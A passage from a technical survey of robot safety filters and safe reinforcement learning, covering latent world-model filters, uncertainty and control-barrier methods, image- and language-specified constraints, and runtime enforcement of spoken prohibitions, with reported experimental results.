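Nakamura and colleagues tested what happens when the recordings leave something out. In the car task, they trained a world model on recordings in which the car never turned right. The resulting filter treated a state as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent a crash. That error is cautious, but in another test the filter allowed spills. The researchers replayed a movement known to spill sweets, using bags the filter had not been trained on. The filter prevented spills from bags of other colours, and from the original bag on a black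 cloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, and with one of them it intervened too late. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags as similar to the original, but the transition model had never learned how they move.

A world model can also wrongly predict that a robot will escape a failure. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that has to avoid a region missing from its training data. The world model predicts that a car driving into this region will jump to a safe spot elsewhere. The reachability equation uses this false prediction, so V marks the approach as safe.

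Their repair treats ignorance as a kind of failure. They train several extra networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. Where the recordings are plentiful, the networks mostly agree, and where there are few or none, they tend to disagree. The filter measures this disagreement, u, after subtracting the randomness that each network already expects. The failure score then becomes

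min{ℓ(z), κ(u_max − u)}

where u_max is the largest disagreement the filter tolerates and κ is a positive scaling factor. A predicted scene that looks perfectly safe now has a negative score if the prediction is too uncertain. The rest of the method stays the same, so the safety policy learns to steer away before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory.

To set u_max, they use conformal prediction, a statistical method that picks a threshold from held-out examples. Suppose there are 99 held-out recordings, and the designer wants at most 5% of familiar recordings to raise a false alarm. The software scores each recording by a value near the top of its range of disagreement, sorts the scores, and takes the 95th smallest as the threshold. A new recording of the same kind will then exceed it at most 5% of the time on average. This guarantee limits false alarms but not how many unfamiliar dangers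 the filter will miss, since there are no examples of those to calibrate on.

Seo and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. They ran each method from 1,000 random starting positions.

| Method | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions the filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
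| Earlier latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Uncertainty filter with no failure examples | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Uncertainty filter with failure examples | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter allowed a third fewer failures than the earlier one but replaced about five times as many actions. The third row shows that uncertainty is a weak substitute for examples of failure. A filter that learned only from successes, and treated everything else as unfamiliar, prevented barely more failures than the earlier design. The way uncertainty is measured also matters. When the researchers left the expected randomness in the measure, failures fell to 18%, but 28% of runs timed out.

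They also tried the filter on a real game of Jenga, in which a robot arm removes a block from a wooden tower and puts it on top. The training recordings contained 90 collapses. The researchers replayed 50 sequences of movements that had brought the tower down, and fewer brought it down with the new filter than with the earlier one.

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be familiar and still be wrong. The M&M's bags may be an example. If the encoder encodes a stiff bag and a soft one almost identically, the networks could all make the same wrong prediction, and u would stay low.

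Two later papers deal with bad predictions more directly. In *When World Models Lie* (2026), Cao and Bansal compare each prediction with what the sensors show a moment later. They use the recent errors to build a set of latent states the robot could plausibly be in. The filter uses the lowest V in that set, so it becomes more cautious after bad predictions and less cautious after good ones. This works only if the error appears before the harm does. A stiff bag might produce such an error as soon as the arm begins to lift it.

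*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) addresses outcomes that vary by chance. In a simulated task where an arm pours blocks, the ordinary latent filter relies on an optimistic prediction of where the blocks will go and intervenes too late when they fall differently. The proposed filter adds disturbances to the predicted latent states so that V accounts for unlucky outcomes as well as typical ones.

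### Interventions that stop the task

A filter that switches to the safety policy can prevent a spill by never letting the arm lift the bag. The safety policy is trained only to get as far from failure as possible. When the ordinary policy resumes, it outputs the same bad lift, the filter blocks it again, and the arm makes no progress on the task.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, replace the switch with a gradual correction. A control barrier function is a score that limits how quickly a system may approach danger. They use Q(z, a), an estimate of V after action a, and allow an action only if

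Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε)

where a_safe is the safety policy's choice and α is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Suppose α = 0.85, ε = 0.05 and the safest action has a Q of 0.65. The right-hand side is 0.85 × 0.60 = 0.51, so any action with a Q of at least 0.56 is allowed. If the safest action has a Q of only 0.15, the minimum is 0.135, and the arm has almost no room to choose. The filter samples thousands of actions and takes the permitted one closest to what the ordinary policy proposed. It can check 7,600 in about 10 milliseconds.

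This didn't work with the original classifier, because a classifier trained on yes-or-no labels jumps from "safe" to "failed" almost at once, and V then jumps too. When a spill is still a long way off, a gentle lift and a reckless one both have a V near the maximum, so the filter can't rank them until it is nearly too late. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions on the dynamics, limiting how steeply ℓ changes also limits how steeply V can change.

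They therefore made two changes to the training. The first is a penalty on the classifier's slope. The software picks a safe latent state and a failed one, takes a random point on the line between them, and penalises the classifier if the rate at which its score changes there differs from a chosen target. This makes the score change gradually between safety and failure, without people having to label how close each image is to a spill. In a simulated car task, the penalty reduced the largest jump in ℓ between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17, and the classifier remained about as accurate.

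The second change is to the actions Q learns from. The earlier method trained Q almost entirely on the safety policy's actions, which might never include grasping the bag, so Q's estimates were poor for the actions the filter had to evaluate. The new version trains Q half on the safety policy's actions and half on those of a policy that attempts the task. When the researchers left out the task policy's actions, the arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials.

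They returned to the bag of sweets and tested the filters from three starting positions, with 20 trials each. The ordinary policy always spilled from one position, never from another, and usually from the third.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Gradual correction, original classifier | 0% | 62% | 38% |
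| Gradual correction, smoothed classifier | 0% | 20% | 80% |

Switching prevented every spill but didn't raise the success rate, because the trials that would have spilled stalled instead. With the smoothed classifier, the filter guided the arm to a safer grip and the ordinary policy finished the lift. All the remaining stalls came from the third position, where the filter succeeded in 40% of trials and sometimes moved the arm into positions that the ordinary policy had not learned to handle.

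The researchers also describe the corrections in the car simulation as 45% smoother, based on an average change in turn rate of 1.1, compared with 2.0 for switching with the smoothed classifier. Switching with the original classifier changed the turn rate by 1.5 on average, so the improvement over that older design was about 27%.

### Changing the constraint with a picture

Each of these filters learns a single constraint during training. If the owner of a sweeping robot wants it to keep crumbs off the left side of the table on Monday and collect them there on Tuesday, someone has to label new failures and train V again. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter that takes a picture from the user showing the objects in the forbidden place and keeps the robot away from similar scenes.

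This requires a measure of likeness. The latent states of a world model can be close together because the lighting or the position of the arm is similar, which tells the filter little about where the crumbs are. The researchers therefore trained a small extra network, the projector, to turn each latent state into a shorter description that keeps what matters for failure. The failure score of a state z, given the latent state z_c of the user's image, is

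ℓ(z; z_c) = −similarity(projected z, projected z_c)

The similarity is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for opposites, and the score falls as the scene gets closer to the forbidden one. The software trains V for every possible constraint at once by repeatedly picking a random image from the recordings and treating it as the state to avoid. Conformal prediction then sets how similar a scene must be to the forbidden one to count as a failure. The more alike two images must be for a user to label them "the same failure", the smaller the forbidden zone.

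The researchers tested the filter on a simulated car with 50 different constraint images. It separated safe from unsafe states with a balanced accuracy, which weights the two classes equally, of 94.2%. Without the projector, its accuracy fell to 75.5%. A filter built for a single fixed obstacle reached 96.5%. Calibrating for forbidden zones with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 metres produced average closest approaches of 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres, so the car stayed farther away when the user chose a larger zone.

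AnySafe was tested by replaying 30 recorded sweeps on a real robot arm, which used a brush to push chocolates across a table toward regions shown in constraint images. It kept the chocolates out of these regions more often than a set of three fixed filters, each trained for one region. When the user chose a place between two of the trained regions, AnySafe marked it as unsafe, but none of the fixed filters did.

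Agrawal and colleagues point out that the filter has been shown to adapt only to images from the world model's training data. The filter is also limited by its projector, which they trained on the positions of objects in the image, so a picture of chocolates by the table edge means "no chocolates here". A user might have meant "nothing that melts near the heater", but the filter can't distinguish the two, because a picture doesn't show which of its features is the problem. A written constraint could specify that feature, provided the software can connect the words to the scene.

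### Hazards a camera cannot show

In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy had a robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate, and defined failure as wax above 72°C. The wax looks much the same at 70°C and 75°C. The ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the safety filter had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An infrared camera supplied the labels automatically.

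Three filters were each tested in 20 trials. The first used an ordinary colour camera and lifted the pan in only 3 trials. The second also received infrared images and lifted the pan in all 20, shortly before the wax overheated. The third received only colour images while running, but its world model had learned to predict infrared images as well, and it also lifted the pan in all 20 trials.

The third result is surprising, because the colour images contain no more information about temperature than before. The colour-only filter did intervene, but its safety policy had not learned that lifting the pan helps, so it usually left the pan on the heat. Training with infrared images seems to have taught the safety policy to lift the pan, but the filter did so earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. This is worthwhile for a hotplate, since a manufacturer could use one expensive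 infrared camera in the laboratory and leave it out of every robot it sells. It would be a poor choice wherever intervening early does harm.

Standard accuracy figures can hide this problem. A simple classifier that used the colour images was right about overheating 87% of the time, but largely because the wax was rarely too hot. Its balanced accuracy was 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers propose measuring how much an image reduces uncertainty about the safety label. On a scale from 0 to 1, the colour images scored 0.22 and the infrared images 0.80. A designer can run this check on recorded data before the robot handles a hot pan.

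In another experiment, a robot arm tipped an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images clearly showed a spill once rice was on the plate, but before that they gave no indication of what was in the bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a world model that used only colour images estimated the chance of a spill at below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the gripper made that mistake once.

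The researchers fixed this by lowering the threshold. They used the recorded spills and conformal prediction to set each filter to let through roughly 12% of spills. The colour-only filter then had to block any movement with a predicted risk above 2%, while the one with touch could allow up to 24%. Both let the arm pour from a full bottle in 7 of 50 trials, so calibration made the colour-only filter about as safe as the other. But with an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the colour-only filter allowed it only 18% of the time, compared with 60% for the filter with touch.

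Mobile robots can also use extra sensors. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* includes trials of filters that used a camera, a laser scanner or both on a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk past a bin about half a metre wide. The filter ran on a separate computer with a powerful graphics card.

### Hazards the world model leaves out

A world model learns to make its next latent state predictable, and it can do that well while dropping details that matter for safety. A safety filter that relies on the latent state can therefore miss a danger that is plainly visible to the camera. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block that was visible in every image.

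The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. They then compared three sources for the filter's latent state: the world model, a world model trained partly on safety labels, and a separate encoder trained only on those labels. They used conformal prediction to calibrate each filter to accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

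| Source of the filter's latent state | Scene pairs judged correctly | Block collisions let through | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained partly on safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The first filter got none of the pairs right because the world model gave the two scenes almost exactly the same latent state. A better classifier could not have fixed this in practice, since the information was lost before it reached the classifier. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped little. Giving the filter a separate encoder halved the number of safe actions it refused, and the ball reached as many goals as it did without a filter. Without a filter, 48% of runs ended in a collision with a wall or the block, compared with 7% with this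 filter.

All three filters met the 2% target, including the one that had lost track of the block. Most dangerous actions in the test led to a wall, and the ball's position and speed were enough to predict many of those. The first filter let through 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, but 15.3% of those in which the block was the cause. A filter can therefore meet a target averaged over all hazards while missing one kind far more often than the rest, so a designer needs to calibrate and test for each hazard separately. The target also applied to random pushes like those in the calibration data, whereas a planner pursuing a goal chooses different ones.

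Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, so the exact rates may not carry over to other robots. But their paired scenes would be easy to copy. For example, one could film the same lift with the bag of sweets open and with it sealed, and check whether the filter's decision changes.

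## Training policies under constraints stated in ordinary language

A sentence can name a hazard directly, which the pictures used by AnySafe cannot, and a robot's owner can write such a sentence without knowing any mathematics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water". Written as a formula, the rule is that the number of steps at which the robot is in lava without having been in water must be zero.

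To train a policy under a rule stated in ordinary language, researchers map the sentence x to a cost function C_x(s, a), which equals 1 if taking action a in state s breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. They then train the policy with that cost, using PPO-Lagrangian or a similar algorithm. In most of this work the policy also receives an encoding of the sentence, so one policy can obey different rules in different episodes. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (2025) proposes the same mapping for software that produces text, with rules such as "Do not reveal private data".

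The hard part is translating a constraint stated in ordinary language into a cost function. In 2020, this required a ground-truth cost function for every constraint in the training set. Later methods have tried to remove that requirement.

### An interpreter trained on true costs

Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called HazardWorld. In its simpler version, a robot moves up, down, left or right on a 13 by 13 grid and sees only the 7 by 7 cells around it. It collects a ball, a box and a key among patches of lava, water and grass. The other version uses a simulated robot from Safety Gym and includes moving obstacles.

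To collect the rules, the researchers showed people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a picture of the surroundings and the details of a hazard, and asked them to warn a friend. An undergraduate removed useless answers such as "asdf". This produced 984 sentences for the grid and 2,381 for the robot, at a cost of about $1,500. The sentences express three kinds of rule:

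- a limit on visits, such as "You can get in lava, but only once"
- a minimum distance, such as "Always stay 1 step away from lava"
- a rule about order, such as "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass"

The method, POLCO, has two parts. One is a constraint interpreter, which takes the sentence and the robot's view as input and outputs a mask and a threshold. For "You can get in lava, but only once", the mask should have a 1 in every visible lava cell and a 0 elsewhere, and the threshold should be 1. For a rule about order, such as a ban on entering water after walking on grass, the interpreter also stores where the robot has been, so the water cells stay at 0 until the robot has walked on grass.

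The second part is the policy network, which receives the view, the mask and the number of violations so far minus the threshold. If the threshold is one visit to lava, this difference starts at 0 − 1 = −1. After one visit it is 0, and another visit would break the rule.

The interpreter trains first, on data from a robot moving at random. The simulator's true cost function supplies the correct mask and threshold for each sentence, and the interpreter learns to reproduce them. The policy then trains with the interpreter as its only source of costs, using an algorithm related to CPO that improves the reward and then moves the policy back to one that satisfies the constraint. Yang and colleagues found that training the interpreter and policy together risked optimising the policy against inaccurate costs.

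The test changed both the task and the sentences. The key, worth 3 points in training, was now worth −3, so the policy had to learn a new task, without any penalties from the true cost function. It also received 197 sentences that were not among the 787 used in training. These were new wordings of rules from the same set, so the test checks the interpreter on paraphrases but not on new kinds of rules.

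Across many settings, POLCO earned at most 11 times as much reward as the alternatives, with at most 1.8 times fewer violations. The most informative comparison was with a single network that took in the sentence and the view together and learned everything at once. This network broke the rules more often on new tasks and in most cases failed to optimise the reward. Separating the interpreter from the policy therefore seems to help, and it also lets the robot follow several rules at once by adding their masks.

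People can now state a rule without writing code, but the engineer still has to write as much as before, because every rule needed a defined true cost before the interpreter could learn from it. In the robot version, the interpreter picks the forbidden object from a fixed list, so it cannot represent a rule about anything else.

### Comparing the rule with a description of the scene

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, removed the true cost function from training. They used two language models pretrained on large amounts of text, so neither had to learn English from a few hundred constraints about hazards such as lava.

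A user might write, "These boots are new and the soles melt, so be careful where you tread." GPT-3.5, a text-generating model, condenses this to "Do not step on lava." A smaller model from the BERT family then converts the short version into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A program also describes what the robot is doing, for example "The robot steps on lava", and the BERT model converts that description into an embedding too.

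The predicted cost of a step is 1 if the similarity between the two embeddings is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise. Lou and colleagues set T to 0.4 for the grid and 0.55 for a simulated robot. For example, a step would have a cost of 1 if the description of the robot on lava had a similarity of 0.7 to the rule, and 0 if "The robot steps on grass" had a similarity of 0.2. PPO-Lagrangian uses these predicted costs to train the policy.

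The BERT model needed some adjustment, because rules about different hazards can look alike to a general-purpose model. The researchers gave it pairs of condensed rules with a target Y, which was 1 if both rules forbade the same thing and 0 if they didn't. They then minimised

½(Y − similarity)²

Adjusting the model took only ten rounds of 128 pairs. It raised the share of real violations that the method caught from 86.6% to 98.0%, and the share of alarms that were correct from 87.4% to 89.8%.

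Condensing the sentence also reduced violations in a layout where lava fills the whole grid except for a single winding path. Policies trained with the condensed rule broke it 3.2 times per episode on average, compared with 6.8 for policies trained with the original wording. The two groups earned similar rewards.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly whether each step broke the rule. GPT-3.5 did worst of all the methods, and GPT-4 did better but still not as well as the similarity score. Both models are now far behind the best available, so this result is little evidence of what a current model could do. The need to query a model at every step is a more lasting obstacle, since training can involve millions of steps.

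On some tasks, the policies trained on predicted costs were safer than those trained on true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be the reason, because the software may flag a risky but permitted action, such as walking along the edge of a cliff, and the policy then learns to avoid it. This helps only if the false alarms happen near real dangers. A false alarm on the only route to the goal would stop the robot from reaching it.

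Much of the hand-coding has moved into the program that describes the scene, which fills in templates written by an engineer. To produce "The robot steps on lava", the program must first detect that the robot is on lava, which is most of what a cost function for lava does. The templates still save work, because one set serves every rule about the objects it covers. But if no template mentions spilled coffee, a user who writes "Don't spill the coffee" gets no protection.

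The comparison also uses a description of a single moment, so it can't be used to count visits to the lava or check whether the robot crossed the grass beforehand. The same idea does extend to groups of robots. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, report comparable rewards and significantly fewer violations when several agents learn under written rules.

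### Rules about what happened earlier

*From Text to Trajectory* (Dong, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator, which compares the sentence stating a constraint with everything the robot has done so far in the episode. The method covers rules about the order and number of visits, as well as rules that involve arithmetic, such as one that gives the robot 20 health points and takes away 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass.

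One network encodes the sentence that states the rule, and another encodes the sequence of observations and actions. They train on pairs in which the sequence ends at the moment the robot breaks the rule. Training makes the encodings of matching pairs similar and those of other pairs dissimilar. It also makes the sentence's encoding dissimilar to that of the earlier part of its own sequence, when the robot had not yet broken the rule. During policy training, the software compares the two encodings after every step and assigns a cost of 1 once their similarity reaches a threshold.

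On test pairs, this caught 98.2% of violations, but 19% of its alarms were false. It also didn't need a separate design for each kind of rule, whereas POLCO's interpreter needed an extra memory for rules about order.

Even a correct signal that a rule has been broken comes late. Under the rule "After you touch lava, don't step on grass!", the decision to cross the lava makes the grass dangerous, but the robot doesn't break the rule until it reaches the grass. Dong and colleagues therefore added a component that assigns earlier steps a cost between 0 and 1. In their example, the robot first walks over grass, which is allowed, and then crosses lava at steps 7 to 9, which have a relatively large cost. At steps 13 to 15 it is on plain floor but heading for grass, and the cost is small but rising.

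The experiments used three constrained training algorithms on the HazardWorld grid and on a simulated robot that drives to a goal. A violation ended the episode, so the average cost is the share of episodes in which the policy broke its rule.

| Task and algorithm | True cost | Predicted cost, violations only | Predicted cost, spread over steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61% | 56% | 28% |
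| Grid, PID Lagrangian | 40% | 52% | 28% |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58% | 43% | 48% |
| Robot, PPO-Lagrangian | 26% | 35% | 19% |
| Robot, PID Lagrangian | 35% | 29% | 11% |
| Robot, FOCOPS | 41% | 23% | 10% |

The learned imitation of the cost function works better than the original, apparently because its costs are spread back to the earlier choice that caused the violation. The true cost correctly records whether the robot broke the rule, but like a supervisor's stop, it comes only at the last step. The middle column supports this explanation. Without spreading, the predicted cost did better than the true cost in four rows and worse in two. With spreading, it did better in all six, and rewards were about the same or higher.

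A second reason is probably that Gelo and colleagues kept each episode's total cost unchanged when they spread it, while Dong and colleagues add the early costs on top of the cost of the violation. Even a safe episode then has a total above zero, which makes the same budget stricter. Training only pushes the sum of these extra costs towards a total that another small network predicts from the sentence, so nothing measured in the simulator fixes their size. A fairer comparison would give the true-cost policies a tighter budget, or spread the true cost in the same way.

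Violation rates also remain high. The best grid policies broke their rule in 28% of episodes, compared with 88% for a policy trained without a constraint. The method carried over to a new layout with a wall of lava, where its violation rate was comparable to that of a policy trained on the true cost, but its ability to recognise violations dropped slightly beyond a certain episode length.

The training pairs come from a robot that moves at random and a program that describes what it did. The program analyses each sequence and fills in a template, much like the one Lou and colleagues used for single moments. An engineer no longer writes a cost function for the policy to train on, but still has to write the program that recognises when a robot has crossed lava and then grass. The training pairs won't include any kind of rule that the program can't describe. Dong and colleagues also wrote a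 checking function by hand for each of their about 200 rules, to provide the true-cost comparison.

*Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) relies on an expert to write the rule in linear temporal logic rather than ordinary language. This logic is related to the signal temporal logic used for the stop-sign rule. An automaton, a small machine with a fixed set of states, tracks how close the robot is to breaking the rule and generates costs for Lagrangian training. The method consistently reduced violations in a navigation task and in the driving simulator CARLA, and kept performance competitive. It suits traffic laws, which an expert can translate once for a whole fleet, better than household rules that change every week.

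### Cost functions written by a language model

Language models can also write the cost function as code. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025), a model was given descriptions of the task and of the numbers in the robot's state, and wrote a function to score the robot's behaviour. For a running robot that should not flip over, the function checked whether the angle of its front tip exceeded 1.57 radians (90 degrees). The robot learned not to flip, whereas one trained without the function flipped often. But the score was used to reweight the robot's reward, so there was no separate cost budget.

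Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe PROCO, a method that uses generated code as a constraint, in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*. They consider a company with many recordings of a robot behaving safely and almost none of it failing, because failures are too dangerous to collect. An algorithm trained on such recordings has almost no examples of what to avoid.

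One of their tasks has a robot push a box past hazards and pillars. The language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, received two descriptions written by people. The first stated the constraint: coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard is unsafe, and so is touching a pillar. The second explained the robot's observation, which includes 16 radar readings for hazards and another 16 for pillars. An object at a distance of d metres, up to 3 metres away, gives a reading of

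(3 − d)/3

so an object 0.3 metres away gives 0.9. The researchers also asked the model to be slightly cautious and to count some near misses as unsafe.

They then ran each version of the function on the safe recordings. A suitably cautious function, they had decided, should mark between 10% and 30% of these samples as unsafe. The model received the actual percentage as feedback and tried again:

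| Version | Unsafe distance from a hazard | Unsafe distance from a pillar | Safe samples marked as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.30 m | 0.45 m | 2% |
| Second | 0.60 m | 0.75 m | 40% |
| Third | 0.45 m | 0.60 m | Accepted as the final version |

PROCO rejects a function for being right about 98% of the safe samples because the next stage needs a wider forbidden zone. In that stage, PROCO learns a model of how the robot moves and uses it to simulate accidents. The model predicts only one step at a time to limit errors, and widening the forbidden zone brings its edge close enough for a single step to cross it. A reachability calculation then estimates the unsafe set.

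The function must also recognise every one of up to 100 examples of unsafe states. For a walking robot with a speed limit of 2.3415, the model first set the threshold 5% below the limit, and the function caught 98 of 100 examples. A 10% margin caught 99, and the model then raised the margin to 15%. The model had interpreted the constraint correctly from the start, but the observation gives the speed at the end of each step, while the true cost depends on the speed during the step. Testing on data revealed this mismatch, which rewording the constraint would not have done.

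Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing algorithms for learning from recordings and tested them on 17 simulated tasks, using recordings with all unsafe samples removed. They counted a policy as safe if its cost averaged no more than 10. They scaled total reward so that the lowest total in the recordings is 0 and the highest is 1.

| Algorithm | Safe tasks without PROCO | Safe tasks with PROCO | Reward without PROCO | Reward with PROCO |
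|---|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 of 17 | 12 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 of 17 | 8 of 17 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The large gain in safety comes with a large loss of reward. With FISOR, the reward was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, so some of these robots were safe largely because they achieved very little. That may be acceptable if the alternative is a robot that repeatedly hits things, but these robots can't yet both stay safe and complete the task.

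The feedback improved safety. When the researchers used the model's first attempt without revision, FISOR with PROCO was safe on only 8 tasks, and its average reward was almost the same, at 0.15. Ten rounds of revision took only about 12 minutes. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as o4-mini, while DeepSeek R1 produced less safe policies.

This method saves more hand-written code than the others here, and the code it produces is short enough for an engineer to read and correct. But the description of the observation is longer than the finished function's logic, and a person has to write it for each robot. The sentence about hazards is also close to code, because it already gives the distance in metres. An owner would be more likely to say "keep well away from the puddles" without specifying a distance.

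The target of 10% to 30% is also set by hand. If the recorded robot almost never went near a hazard, a function would have to mark harmless states as unsafe to reach 10%. The method also still needs the 100 unsafe examples. In these experiments they came from an existing dataset of simulated robots, whose failures cause no physical damage.

### Simple worlds and harder sentences

These four methods have worked only in very simple worlds. The grid has three hazards, each with its own kind of cell, and most of the simulated robots use the presorted sensor readings of the Safety Gym family. None of the policies had to find a puddle in a camera image. Yang and colleagues suggested deriving the mask from boxes around objects in an image, but left this to future work.

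A model trained on images and text could replace the templates and the sorted sensor readings. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a vision-language model to give each driving situation a safety score, which is then used in training. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) and work by Tetteh and Fleming use CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a sentence such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". These methods are limited by how well the model recognises danger.

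Household rules are also harder to check than rules about lava. The robot-arm benchmark *MANIGUARD* (2026) has a task where the robot must close a hinged jar with a can of beans inside and carry it to a goal. The jar must stay on the table until the lid is closed, and it must not fall. To turn these rules into a cost, software must detect whether the lid is shut and whether the jar is resting on something, and neither is a property of a single grid cell.

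Language models can also misread the rule itself. In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added short, one-sentence constraints to standard planning problems. They tested four reasoning models, which either wrote the plan themselves or translated the problem into a formal language for a conventional planner. The added sentence consistently halved performance. Newer models may well do better, but these were among the best at the time.

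*SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for testing household agents, found that most failures involved conditional prohibitions, such as rules that apply only while an appliance is on. Suppose an owner says, "Don't put anything on the hob while it's hot." A cost function that drops the condition forbids the robot from ever using the hob as a shelf, which is only inconvenient. One that checks whether the hob is on rather than hot lets the robot put a plastic bowl on a ring that someone turned off a minute ago. Someone therefore has to test the cost function on examples of hot and cold hobs before training.

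## Enforcing language constraints while the robot is running

Some constraints become known only after a policy has been trained. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, gave a small wheeled robot the instruction "Don't go under the standing desk" just as it set off across a cluttered office. The people who trained the robot could not have known about that desk, or that its owner would mind. A nurse might ask a delivery robot to be quiet around one patient's bed, or a warehouse worker might close off an aisle with tape for an afternoon. Retraining a policy for every such constraint would take far too long.

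A vision-language-action model takes instructions in words, so the obvious way to impose a constraint is to add it to the instruction. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested this on OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model that had learned ten tasks in one simulated scene. They told it not to do one of the ten, for example with "do not put the bowl on the stove". OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. When told to do a task, it succeeded 78% of the time, so the word "not" had no detectable effect.

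None of the ten training instructions contained a negation, and the result comes from one model in one scene, so other VLAs may do better. But *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* gives a similar example with π0.5, a newer VLA, which tried to grasp a bowl after being instructed "do not hit or grasp any object". Srivastava and Aqlan advise enforcing prohibitions outside the instruction. A safety filter can do that, but only after another component has turned the prohibition into a failure set.

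### Marking the object on a map

Santos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, did this with a map. Their robot starts with a floor plan of walls and furniture, which it builds from its own sensors, and with the unsafe set for that plan. The sentence about the desk would then go through four steps:

1. OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a written description, draws a rectangle around the desk in the camera image.
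2. The software uses the camera's depth readings to project the rectangle onto the floor plan, and adds the area to the failure set.
3. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability recomputes the unsafe set. It starts from the previous solution, because a new no-go area changes the answer only in its neighbourhood.
4. The filter lets the robot's planner steer until the robot reaches the edge of the unsafe set, and then takes over.

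OWLv2 only locates objects, and the later steps don't use the word "under", so the method would mark much the same area for "don't bump into the standing desk". This happens to work for a desk, since the marked area includes the floor beneath it. But the area is a rectangle, so it also includes the floor and wall visible between the desk's legs. When Feng and colleagues ran this method in their office, with their own filter in place of the reachability calculation, the forbidden area was so large that the robot ran out of time before it reached its goal.

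Santos and colleagues tested the full method in two simulated homes, where the robot had to keep off an expensive rug or out of a corner with a floor mat and weights. An ordinary map treats a rug as free floor. The full method obeyed the rule and avoided collisions in both homes. With the same updated map but no filter, the robot collided in one home and drove over the rug in the other. A real robot told to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape went around it and reached its goal in 26 seconds, while a planner without the rule cut through the tape and took 18. The paper reports whether each scenario passed or failed but gives no success rate over repeated runs, so the method can work, but it is hard to tell how often.

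The wording of the command greatly changed the size of the forbidden area in the corner with the weights. The area was 0.83 times the true size when the command named the floor mat and weights, but 4.04 times the true size, covering most of the room, when it named an "exercise station". For the rug, all four wordings gave roughly the right size.

The timing of the command also mattered. In one test, the unsafe set took 3 seconds to update, and a robot at the top simulated speed of 1 m/s travels 3 metres in that time. When the command came 12 seconds into the drive, the robot was already too close to avoid the corner completely, so the filter could only steer it out as fast as possible.

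### Filling in a template

Feng and colleagues add a readable step between the sentence and the map. A language model, GPT-4o, converts each sentence into a form with five fields. The table uses invented numbers to show how it might fill in the form for two sentences.

| Field | Meaning | "Don't go under the standing desk" | "Move slowly on the carpet" |
|---|---|---|---|
| type | Kind of constraint | Spatial exclusion | Kinematic modulation |
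| obj | Object it refers to | Standing desk | Carpet |
| buffer | Extra distance to keep | 0 m | 0 m |
| vel_max | Speed limit | None | 0.3 m/s |
| angular_vel_max | Limit on turning | None | 0.5 rad/s |

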